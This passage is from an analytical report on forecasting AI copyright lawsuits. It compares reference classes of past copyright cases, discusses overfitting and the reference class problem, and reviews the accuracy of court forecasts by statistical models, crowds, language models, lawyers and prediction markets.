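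Past cases offer little evidence about how much the source of the copies matters. In the three cases involving pirated files, users supplied the files. None of the defendants that made copies themselves had taken them from a pirate library, so no case in the table resembles what Meta and Anthropic did. Texaco, MP3.com and ReDigi lost even though the source was lawful. Both judges in the generative AI cases excused training on pirated books, although Alsup refused to excuse the library Anthropic kept.

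Copyright owners still argue that how a defendant obtained the works should matter. Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross's use of a contractor showed bad faith, according to Stevens & Lee, and the Copyright Alliance wants Judge Stein to count knowing piracy heavily against OpenAI. A pirated source probably matters more to settlement than to rulings on training, because it makes a finding of wilful infringement much more likely, and that finding raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work.

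Whether defendants made the copies themselves doesn't predict whether they won. Google, the piano-roll makers, the cable companies and the government's medical librarians all made their own copies and won. MP3.com and ReDigi did too but lost, which is why this feature seemed to predict the outcome among the home-copying cases alone. Who made the copies still matters because it determines whether *Cox* applies.

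The damages column matches the outcomes almost perfectly, which is a reason for suspicion. Judges usually decide fair use before they consider damages, and none of the four fair use factors is whether the defendant can afford to lose. Money does pay for appeals, as it did for Sony and Cox. But MP3.com, Napster, Grokster and ReDigi were all young companies that gave listeners the record companies' own songs, so the column may only be separating music start-ups from other defendants.

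The AI rulings fit this pattern. The lawsuit had already put Ross out of business, Meta could easily have paid 13 authors, and *Bartz* had only three named plaintiffs when Judge Alsup ruled on fair use. But Meta and Anthropic differ from Ross in so many ways that their wins are weak evidence about the effect of damages in particular.

Damages make more sense as a predictor of settlement, but only when they are large enough to threaten the defendant and the defendant can afford to settle. MP3.com and Anthropic met both conditions, and both settled. The thirteen authors who sued Meta could not win enough to threaten it, so that case went to a ruling. Napster and ReDigi had too little money to offer. Google is the counterexample, since it could have afforded to lose and still agreed to pay $125 million in 2008, but that deal would also have given it a new business selling books.

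How widely a technology is used is a weak guide to how courts will rule. Napster lost despite having millions of users, and Diamond won when it had only just launched the Rio. Wide use is a better guide to what people do after a ruling, since file sharing continued after Napster and Grokster shut down. All three AI rulings fit the pattern, but they would also fit nearly any theory that favours big companies, and two of them came from the same courthouse in the same week.

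### Why a dozen cases can support almost any story

Six yes-or-no features make 64 possible combinations. The 12 disputes cover only eight of them, even if we count the two unclear cells as bearable. None of the 12 matches Meta's combination in *Kadrey*. Meta copied pirated books itself, kept the text from users, could afford to lose, and ran a widely used product at a time when licences were on sale.

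A complete forecasting rule assigns a win or a loss to each of the 64 combinations. The 12 past results determine eight of those assignments and leave the other 56 open, so 2⁵⁶ rules, about 72 quadrillion, match all 12 results. Exactly half of these rules predict that Meta wins, and half predict that it loses. Matching the past is therefore no reason to believe a rule unless the rule is also simple.

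Statisticians call this danger overfitting. A model overfits when it fits accidental features of the cases used to build it as well as any real pattern, so it predicts new cases worse than a simpler model would. People get the same result when they patch a story each time it fails, even though nobody searches through quadrillions of rules.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reads the appeals ruling in *Ross* as being about what the model was for. The obvious way to account for the ruling is to add a seventh feature, whether the defendant competes directly with the copyright owner. This feature explains *Ross* very well, but it doubles the number of possible combinations to 128. We would also have to explain why Connectix won even though its product competed with Sony's PlayStation, and why Texaco, an oil company, lost to publishers of scientific journals.

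Trying many features has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster invents a meaningless feature by tossing a coin for each dispute. The chance that it sorts at least 11 of the 12 disputes correctly, with heads standing for either outcome, is 0.6%. With 50 meaningless features, the chance that at least one does so well is 27%. Lawyers and scholars have proposed many features, and readers mostly hear about the ones that worked.

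The licence pattern deserves some credit because Lee and Grimmelmann gave a legal reason for it. They found it in *Texaco*, *MP3.com* and *Google Books*, so those three cases can't also test it. The pattern fits the outcome in eight of the other nine cases. Even that score is generous, because whoever fills in such a table already knows who won.

### Remembered winners

The defendants' win rate also depends on which disputes are included. People easily remember technologies that survived their lawsuits, such as the video recorder, the photocopier and cable television. Napster, which is famous for losing, is a rare exception. Leaving out MP3.com, Grokster and ReDigi, which fewer people remember, improves the defendants' record from seven wins in 12 disputes to seven in nine.

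Relying on famous court cases has a similar effect. Six of the disputes ended at the Supreme Court, and defendants won five of them, counting the tie over library photocopying as a win. They won only two of the six that ended in lower courts. Most copyright suits never reach the Supreme Court, so a forecaster who knows only its decisions will be too optimistic about a developer's chances before a trial judge. The 12 disputes also leave out some of the Court's copyright cases, including the 2014 loss by Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet.

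Some companies gave in before a judge wrote anything, and some investors presumably refused to fund a product because they feared a lawsuit. These failures are the least visible, and no count of rulings can correct for them because nobody recorded them.

### Choosing the class that suits the client

A developer that bought books and trained a popular chatbot on them would belong to two groups of past defendants with very different records. Defendants with a lawful source and a widely used technology won five of six disputes, but defendants who made the copies themselves while licences were on sale lost all three. The developer's lawyer could cite the first record and the authors' lawyer could cite the second, and both would be correct.

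Real advocates also tend to cite precedents that favor their side. OpenAI wrote that "long-standing and widely accepted precedents" support training as fair use. The Copyright Alliance tells Stein that earlier cases "may be instructive, but they do not dictate the outcome", but it also cites cases to support its own position, including the copy-shop case and *TVEyes*.

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) shows how litigants choose comparison groups that help their case. In its invented example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her ordinary risk look low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant compares her with smokers. Lawyers offer only plausible groups like these because they know jurors would reject an absurd one, such as women who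 own blue handbags, like sushi and drive red sedans. Jurors can't use common sense to choose between the plausible groups.

### How legal scholars answer the problem

The scholars' favourite example is Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler. In December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport found 427.4 grams of heroin inside him. He had made seven earlier trips between Nigeria and the United States, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried in total. Nobody had weighed the earlier loads, so the prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport to estimate them. The expert calculated a 99% chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on those trips, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

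Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson objected in 2001 that Shonubi belonged to many classes, including toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, a group that smuggles very little heroin. The three approved when an appeals judge threw out a sentence based partly on the statistics. In a later paper, Colyvan and Regan described the problem as uncertainty about which statistical model to use.

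The experts at the trial agreed that other smugglers were the right comparison but disagreed about the total amount smuggled. One simple model multiplied the load from the final trip by the number of trips. One expert instead drew seven loads at random from the 117 known ones and repeated this 100,000 times. Another expert replied that smugglers probably start with small loads and get caught once they carry large ones, in which case both models would overstate the total.

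Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, are more sceptical. They examine attempts to quantify the value of carpet fibres, DNA matches and other evidence, and conclude that such models explain much less about that value than their inventors think. Their main reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the number depends on which class of cases the evidence is compared with, and nothing in nature makes one class the right choice.

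Dale Nance agrees in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) that the problem is everywhere, but replies that researchers never assumed there was one correct class that anyone could find without judgement. Expert witnesses commonly work with several classes and give a range. Mike Redmayne adds that ordinary evidence has the same weakness, since a witness may belong both to the class of people who give detailed descriptions and to the class of people who seem nervous. A lawyer's favourite precedent has the problem too, because a single analogy is a reference class with one member.

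Cheng thinks statisticians have largely solved the problem. He compares choosing a class to drawing a line through points on a graph, such as students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line, like a class that is too broad, may miss a real bend. A very wiggly curve, like a class that is too narrow, will pass close to every point but predict the next student badly. Statisticians have formulas that reward a close fit and penalise complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to compare the classes the two sides offer.

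He admits that nobody knows how to find the best reference class. A court doesn't need to find it, because it only has to decide which side's class is better. Forecasters have a harder task because they have no opposing sides to narrow the choice to two.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin (2010) prefers a simpler method, which is to find the features that correlate with the outcome and then use the past cases that share all of them with the new case. If there are too few such cases, broader classes that share only some of the features still contain information, but they may conflict. For example, in an imaginary world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, the two classes give conflicting estimates of whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is a millionaire. Franklin says nobody has solved the problem of how to resolve such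 conflicts.

### Cheng's method on the lyrics case

Take the question of whether Judge Lee will find that Anthropic's training on song lyrics was fair use. The best-known of the formulas is Akaike's Information Criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of win rates the forecaster has to estimate, and *L* is the probability of the actual results under those rates. Lower scores are better. To divide the disputes by licences, for example, the forecaster estimates two rates, six wins in six without licences and one in six with them. The first rate gives its group's results a probability of 1, so *L* is (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or 0.067. The score is 4 + 5.4 = 9.4.

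| How the 12 disputes are divided | Rates estimated | AIC | Forecast that Anthropic wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 18.3 | 58% |
| By who copies | 2 | 20.3 | 57% |
| By licences | 2 | 9.4 | 17% |
| By ruinous damages | 2 | 10.0 | 88% |
| By licences and who copies | 4 | 11.8 | 0% |
| By all six features | 8 | 16.0 | 0%, from *Texaco* alone |

In the damages row, "bearable" includes the two unclear cases and Anthropic's exposure of about $75 million. The last row assumes that the lyrics came from lawful sources and that Claude gives them to users.

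The method rejects dividing cases by who copies, which scores worse than not dividing them at all. It also penalises dividing them by all six features, which fits the past perfectly but leaves Anthropic in a class with one oil company. However, dividing by licences and dividing by damages score almost the same, though the first gives a forecast of 17% and the second 88%. Franklin would look at the overlap, meaning cases where licences were on sale and the defendant could bear the damages. These include *Texaco*, which the defendant lost, and *Cox*, which the defendant won.

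Adding the three AI rulings changes the order. The score for licences rises to 15.5 and the score for damages only to 10.5, so damages are now clearly ahead, with a forecast of 90%. It would be unwise to use that forecast, because the formula does not account for the legal rule that a defendant's wealth is not a reason to find fair use, or for the fact that most of the ruined defendants were music start-ups. The formula was also designed for large samples, and 12 or 15 cases are very few.

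Franklin accepts using prior knowledge to decide which features are relevant, provided that experts or opposing lawyers can challenge it. For the lyrics case, the most relevant knowledge is probably about the court. Lee sits in the same district as Alsup and Chhabria, who both refused to count lost training fees as harm, while most of the fair use rulings behind the licence pattern came from New York. That is a good reason to put Anthropic's chances well above 17%. They are still well below 90%, because the publishers, unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, also allege that Claude gives users the lyrics.

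## How accurate have forecasts of court cases been?

A single ruling from Judge Lee can't show whether the 17% or the 90% forecast came from the better method, because either outcome is possible under both. Researchers judge a method by its results over many cases. They have plenty of results for the US Supreme Court and a fair number for ordinary trials, but for the AI copyright suits there are only a few small forecasting markets, and few of their questions have closed.

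### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecaster picked the winner. It treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast alike. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes account of confidence:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than saying 50% every time.

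Both measures need a benchmark. The Supreme Court mostly picks cases that the justices suspect a lower court got wrong, so it reverses far more often than it affirms. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) calculates that always predicting reversal, which requires no legal knowledge, would have been right in 73% of the cases from the term that began in October 2024. A pundit with the same record that term would therefore have shown no skill.

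### Models, experts and crowds at the Supreme Court

The best-known contest took place in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes a statistical model built from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. The model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party had brought it and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. It ran these facts through classification trees, which are short series of questions that end in a predicted vote. Justice O'Connor's tree, for example, predicted that she would vote to reverse whenever the ruling below was liberal.

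The model's forecasts were compared with those of 83 experts, of whom 71 were academics and 38 had clerked for a justice. Two or three experts forecast each case in their own field, and they could read anything they liked. All forecasts, including the model's, were due before oral argument.

The model predicted 75% of the 68 cases correctly, and the experts got 59% of their 171 predictions right. The experts did somewhat better when pooled, with the majority right in 40 of the 61 cases (66%) where most of them agreed. They were also slightly better than the model at predicting individual votes, at 67.9% against 66.7%. They did worse on outcomes mainly because they were worst at predicting the votes of O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, as she had in *Sony*.

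Martin and colleagues point out that the experts concentrated on a few leading cases, as lawyers learn to do. The model gave all 628 decisions equal weight and ignored the Court's reasons. This suggests that forecasting the AI suits from *Google Books* or *Napster* alone is risky. But the experts clearly beat the model on eight cases about judicial power, most of which raised narrow questions of procedure. In one of them, the model predicted a 5–4 reversal, while all three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 affirmance. Detailed legal knowledge seems to help most when the answer depends on the wording of a statute or a precedent.

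A single term provides few cases for testing a model. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that could predict decisions from any term since 1816. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many classification trees, each grown on a different random portion of the data. For each term, they trained the model only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes.

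The longest record is not always the best reference class. In their data, the Court affirmed in 60% of cases over the two centuries, so a forecaster who relied on the full history would have predicted "affirm" every time and been wrong about most of the recent cases.

Crowds have done better than these models. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, the same three researchers (2017) studied FantasySCOTUS, a free online tournament in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. Between 2011 and 2017, more than 7,000 people made predictions on 425 cases. The researchers tried over 275,000 ways of combining the predictions, such as counting only experienced players or giving more weight to those with good records. The best combination got 80.8% of the cases right. That figure slightly overstates the crowd's accuracy because it is the best of so many attempts,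 although most of the other combinations also beat the simple benchmark.

The tournament's players had two advantages over the experts of 2002. They could change their predictions until midnight before the decision, long after hearing the justices question the lawyers. The researchers also dropped cases that the parties settled or the Court dismissed, including one that had drawn thousands of predictions, but someone forecasting a live lawsuit can't exclude those outcomes.

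### Tests of AI systems

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, on briefs, lower-court rulings, argument transcripts and votes from 2010 to mid-2024, then tested it on the following term. The table compares the model with the earlier methods.

| Forecaster | Terms | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 2002 | 59% | 68% |
| Six-fact model | 2002 | 75% | 67% |
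| Random forest | 1816–2015 | 70% | 72% |
| Best FantasySCOTUS combination | 2011–2016 | 81% | – |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 2024 | 76% | about 80% |
| Stiglitz's AI model | 2024 | 82% | 74% |
| Always "reverse" | 2024 | 73% | 65% |

The test term had fewer than 60 cases, so the AI model predicted three or four more outcomes correctly than the crowd did, and about five more than always predicting reversal would have. The crowd was still better at predicting votes, but a forecaster can get many votes right and miss the one that decides the case. The 2002 model did better on outcomes for much the same reason.

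The model's Brier score for votes was 0.17. Giving every vote a 65% chance of being for reversal would have scored about 0.23, so the model removed about a quarter of the error. Stiglitz compares the model's score with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with complete certainty every time, which is easier to beat. The model was also well calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Its probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average.

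Priest and Klein's theory holds that parties settle lopsided cases and fight the close ones. Calibrated probabilities can help test it by showing whether a win rate near one half comes from close cases or from a mixture of certain wins and certain losses. Stiglitz found that the predicted chances of reversal clustered a little above 50%, with few hopeless cases, which mostly supports the theory. If the same is true of fair use rulings, even an excellent forecaster will rarely be justified in giving a 90% probability.

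Stillwell and Harrington (2026) were more critical of general chatbots. In *Predicting the Court*, they asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models got many votes right, but often just by assuming that conservatives would vote together and so would liberals. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. This weakness matters for copyright, where ideology is a poor guide to how justices will vote. In *Cox*, a copyright case from that term, all nine justices agreed on who should win.

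In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave leading models 464 questions on many subjects from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's but were clearly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights, checking their predictions and having law students grade their reasoning. The reasoning matters because a model that predicts the winner for a bad reason will probably fail when the law changes.

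The Economist's SCOTUSbot imitates each justice using their votes, speeches and writings. In *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, the magazine calls earlier versions of the bot "reasonably accurate", which is too vague to score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, invited people to compete against the bot in its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025). Justice Sotomayor said the bot shows "we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*.

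Most of this evidence concerns the Supreme Court, where nine well-known justices decide whether to affirm or reverse a lower court. Nearly all the AI suits are before single trial judges, who have no lower court decision to review and may never rule.

### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested how well trial lawyers forecast ordinary lawsuits. The researchers asked American lawyers with a trial coming up to name the minimum result they would count as a win, and to estimate their chance of doing at least that well. They called the lawyers after the cases ended and obtained results for 481 cases. The lawyers had put their chances at 64% on average, and 57% of them met their goals.

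The errors were larger than that seven-point gap at both ends of the confidence range. Lawyers who put their chances below 50%, at 27% on average, succeeded 48% of the time. Those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. A client who hears "90%" or "25%" should therefore adjust the estimate well towards 50%.

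The error also depended on the side.

| Lawyer for | Average confidence | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs overestimated their chances of meeting their own goals for a case by about 13 percentage points, while lawyers for civil defendants overestimated theirs by only two or three. If this carries over to copyright, a forecaster should discount predictions from authors' lawyers more than those from developers' lawyers. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers may simply have set more ambitious goals.

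Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. The researchers also asked some lawyers to list reasons they might fail before estimating their chances of success, but the average estimate was 64.3% with or without the list. Lawyers may be overconfident partly because they remember some losses as wins, and so get little useful feedback. When the researchers asked afterwards, 66% said they had met their original goal, nine percentage points more than actually had.

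These results come from cases that moved fairly quickly. The researchers initially interviewed 859 lawyers but dropped 331 cases because the court postponed the trial until after the study ended. Most of the AI suits would have been dropped too.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined how well lawyers and clients judged settlement offers in 2,054 California cases. In each case, both sides refused the other's last offer and went on to trial or arbitration. The study counted a refusal as an error if the award was no better for that side than the offer. By this test, plaintiffs erred in 61% of the cases and defendants in 24%. In the remaining 15%, the award fell between the two offers and both sides gained by refusing.

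Defendants erred less often but paid much more for it. A plaintiff's error cost $43,100 on average, and a defendant's cost $1.14 million.

An "error" of this kind need not come from a bad forecast. Suppose a defendant offers $50,000, and the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $500,000 and a 60% chance of getting nothing. Refusing is worth $200,000 on average, but the study would count it as an error six times out of ten. The real figures are roughly similar, with an average award of about $536,000 across all the cases and an average offer of about $112,000. Plaintiffs as a group therefore gained a lot by refusing, before legal costs, although most of them would have done better to accept.

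Kiser and colleagues left out class actions, so their figures can't be applied directly to a case like *Bartz*, but the defendants' rare and very expensive mistakes resemble the risk Anthropic paid to avoid. A company facing that risk needs a forecast of how much it could lose as well as its chance of winning.

### Forecasts of the earlier technology cases

Dated probability forecasts for the famous copyright cases are hard to find. Commentators mostly wrote that a case was close or that one side should win, and neither kind of statement can be scored for accuracy. *What are the odds the Supreme Court finds AI training is fair*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, guesses that before *Sony* and *Google v. Oracle*, most people would have put the odds against fair use at more than 50%. That guess is probably right, but it was made after both defendants had won.

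A forecaster who always predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse the appeals court would have been right about *Sony*, *Grokster*, *Aereo*, *Google v. Oracle* and *Cox* without knowing any copyright law. The same forecaster would have been wrong about *Warhol*, where the Court affirmed. Six well-known cases are too few to show that copyright cases differ from others, and people may remember reversals better, but the result fits the Court's general tendency to reverse.

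The rule favours neither owners nor developers. Sony, Google and Cox had lost in the appeals court, while Aereo and Grokster had won there. If the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case on generative AI, the best first guess is that whoever lost in the appeals court has roughly a two-in-three to three-in-four chance of winning. We can't turn that guess into odds for the developer until an appeals court has ruled. It also doesn't apply to cases the Court declines to hear, such as *Google Books*.

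Predicting the winner in *Cox* would not have been enough to predict the legal rule. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep the older, broader test of contributory liability. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had also urged the Court to keep that test, but the majority did not. A forecaster who expected a 9–0 win for Cox but assumed a narrow ruling would have misjudged the consequences for AI companies.

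### What the markets expected

Most of the published forecasts on AI copyright are on two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines probabilities entered by its members. Manifold's members trade shares with play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability, so a price of 46 means 46%.

In June 2023, Metaculus asked whether, before 2026, a US court would fine a company or order it to pay claimants at least $100 million because of how it used data to train a large AI model. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) was 10% when 60 people had contributed, and had fallen to 4% at some point after mid-July 2025. A one-day copy of the question, Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), opened on October 30, 2025 and closed that day at 15.5%. The copy included automated forecasters as well as people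 and weighted every forecaster equally. The difference between 4% and 15.5% may therefore reflect who was forecasting, news of the *Bartz* settlement that September, or both.

The *New York Times* case attracted more questions than any other. Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit* (2023) opened two days after the newspaper sued. At one early point, its 35 forecasters gave a 53% chance to a settlement, 27% to a win for OpenAI and Microsoft, 15% to a win for the *Times* and 5% to anything else.

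Manifold's members opened several markets on the case, and their prices ranged widely:

- In Manifold's *New York Times vs. OpenAI* (2023), the *Times* had a 25% chance of winning on any count, OpenAI had 20%, and a settlement had 32%. The remaining 23% went to other outcomes. About 400 people had traded.
- Manifold's *Will the New York Times win a case against OpenAI/Microsoft* stood at 46%. It counted a settlement as a win, but only before the end of 2025.
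- Manifold's *Will the New York Times (NYT) achieve a favorable outcome* stood at 79%. It counted a ruling for the newspaper on any major claim, or a settlement with money or other concessions.

Market estimates of the chance that the *Times* would win range from 15% to 79%, depending mostly on what counts as winning. On the first of the three Manifold markets, for instance, the chance of a win or a settlement is 57%, more than twice the chance of a win alone.

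These markets are also tiny. The 46% market had 48 traders, and Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025), about the studios' suit against the image generator Midjourney, had five forecasters. Traders on the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi bet more than $10 million on the Supreme Court's decision about President Trump's tariffs. The government's chances on those sites fell from about 40% to 25% on the day of oral argument, and it lost in February 2026. That much money gives people a reason to correct a bad price, which can last for months on a play-money market with a few dozen traders.

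Commentators have also estimated the odds in AI copyright cases. After Judge Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025, Jason Calacanis, a co-host of the *All-In* podcast, put the chance that OpenAI would lose to the *Times* at "5 or 10%". The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World called this inexplicable, since a court had just rejected fair use in AI training, and put the chance that fair use would fail at 50% or more. The blog also reported an estimate from ChatGPT, a 60% chance that the Supreme Court would find fair use.

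One ruling won't settle that argument, but when two forecasts are for the same event, the one nearer to the true chance has the better expected Brier score. The midpoint between Calacanis's 7.5% and the blog's 50% is about 29%, so his forecast is better only if OpenAI's true chance of losing is below 29%. That seems too optimistic for OpenAI, because appeals courts and trial judges are both split. The forecasts also describe slightly different events, since Calacanis was talking about one lawsuit and the blog about the Supreme Court. If the *Times* settles, neither can be scored.

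### When a $1.5 billion payment counts as "no"

In July 2025, Manifold had a prediction market on *Bartz* titled *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages*. It would resolve "yes" if any court ordered Anthropic to pay $1 billion or more in damages, even if a higher court later overturned the award, and "no" if the case ended in any other way, including a settlement.

About six weeks later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The market's creator confirmed that this would count as "no" once the judge approved it, and the price was 3%. One trader said there should have been a market that resolved "yes" on the news, and asked whether one existed. Anyone who correctly predicted that the authors would get more than a billion dollars, and bought "yes" on the only obvious market, would have lost the bet.

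The creator had written clear rules and answered questions about them, so people who read only the title were to blame for any confusion. The $100 million question on Metaculus was harder to interpret. A judge approves a settlement by signing an order, so a forecaster could argue that the company pays under that order. That argument doesn't affect the result here, because final approval came in July 2026, after the deadline. But the question also required the payment to be "because of how they used data to train" a model, and Alsup had excused the training and left only the pirated library for trial. If a jury had awarded $2 billion for the library in December 2025, forecasters could have disagreed about whether it counted.

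The "favorable outcome" market has a different defect, which is that two of its rules can conflict. A ruling for the newspaper on any major claim counts as "yes", but a partial outcome without a clear win counts as "no". If Judge Stein finds that training was fair use but that ChatGPT infringed by reciting articles, the first rule supports "yes" and the second could easily support "no". Such a split is quite likely, given how the judges have treated separate uses so far, so a trader at 79% was partly betting on how the market's creator would read the rules.

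### Right about the winner, wrong about the date

By the end of 2025 the *Times* had neither won nor settled, so the 46% market should have resolved "no", even if the newspaper wins everything later. When that market's price was 46%, the "favorable outcome" market's was 77%. If both had defined winning the same way, these prices would have implied a 60% chance (46 divided by 77) that a victory, if it came, would come by the end of 2025. The definitions differ somewhat, so this estimate is rough, but it was far too optimistic. The parties did not ask for a ruling on fair use until September 2026.

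People who follow the cases closely also get the timing wrong. In August 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World used court schedules to predict which trial judge would rule next on fair use. It correctly predicted no new ruling that year, except possibly one by Alsup. It named Judge Saylor, who was hearing the record companies' suit against Suno, as the likely next judge, and listed five others who might rule in 2026. By the end of July 2026, none of the six had ruled on fair use. The next fair use decision came from the Third Circuit, in a case that had begun before any of theirs.

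The calendar for the lyrics case then had Lee hearing the motions on April 29, 2026, or a month later if she granted the parties' request. She heard argument in late October, so the schedule slipped by about five or six months in a little over a year. The blog also predicted that *Bartz* would "very likely" be on appeal before the Suno motions were due, but Anthropic settled within weeks. A schedule lists what will happen if the parties keep litigating, so a forecaster who uses one needs to allow separately for delay and settlement.

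### Scores for the closed questions

Four yes-or-no questions on AI copyright have closed, either because the deadline passed or because the case ended. The scores below are based on how each question's wording fits what happened. The score for the $100 million question uses the earliest available price.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders $100 million or more over training before 2026 | 10% | No | 0.010 |
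| *Times* wins or gets a settlement before the end of 2025 | 46% | No | 0.212 |
| *Times* gets $1 billion or more before 2026 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Court orders Anthropic to pay $1 billion or more | 3% | No | 0.001 |

The markets' average score is 0.056, far better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. That doesn't show that the markets are good at forecasting copyright cases, because all four answers were "no". Someone who knew nothing about the cases and gave each question a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025. The Anthropic price also dates from after the settlement, when there was almost nothing left to predict.

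A fifth question, on the outcome of the *Times* case, could make the average score much worse. Metaculus set the question to close at the end of 2025, when the case was still going. If the site kept that deadline, the only answer that fits is "other", which early forecasters had given 5%. The score for a question with several answers is half the sum of the squared gaps, which keeps it on the same scale. The forecast would then score 0.63, worse than the 0.40 from giving each of the five answers 20%, and the average for all five questions would rise to 0.17. If Metaculus extended the deadline, there is no score yet.

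These five tests are also not independent, because three depended on the *Times* case staying unresolved through 2025 and the other two largely on Anthropic settling before a jury could make an award.

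## How can past cases be turned into a probability?

A price of 46% on Manifold combines the guesses of a few dozen traders, and nobody can check how the traders made them. Green and Armstrong, who told the story of Milford Haven, designed a method called structured analogies, which leaves a written record of each step. Experts supply and rate the past cases, but a fixed rule turns their ratings into a forecast.

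### Structured analogies, step by step

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the dispute and lists its possible outcomes. The administrator should take advice from unbiased experts, or from experts whose biases point in opposite directions.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar disputes, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert lists as many past cases as possible without considering how similar they are.
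4. The expert notes the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome that best matches how that case ended.
5. The administrator applies a rule to the ratings. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated highest.

In the sample questionnaire, an expert forecasts the outcome of a hostile bid for a telephone company. The expert lists a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover best matches the outcome "succeeded at about the offer price", so that outcome is the forecast.

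Listing cases before judging them helps keep a forecaster from stopping at a convenient one. An AI developer's lawyer who followed these steps would have to list MP3.com and TVEyes before explaining how they differ from the developer's case.

### How well it worked

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, disguising those that were already over. They emailed specialists in conflict and forecasting descriptions of up to two pages, each with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts used structured analogies, while others simply gave their judgment.

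| Conflict | Right by chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telephone takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| New way of selling appliances | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two nations' dispute over water | 33% | 50% | 92% |
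| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Experts who thought of two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. Accuracy reached 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy. Long experience as a conflict specialist didn't improve accuracy, and neither did discussing the problem with other people.

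The fixed rule also did slightly better than the forecasts the experts made after completing the exercise, 42% of which were right. In 22 cases, the experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right in 45% of those cases.

These results are encouraging, but eight conflicts are a small sample, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute. The researchers didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. They also moved 44 forecasts by people who could think of no analogies into the unaided group. Those forecasts were slightly better than the rest of that group's, so the move didn't favor the new method. But everyone left in the structured group could think of a similar case, and they may have known more to begin with.

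None of the eight cases involved copyright or depended on a judge's ruling. In most, the parties bargained or decided whether to carry out a threat, which is more like settling a lawsuit than deciding fair use.

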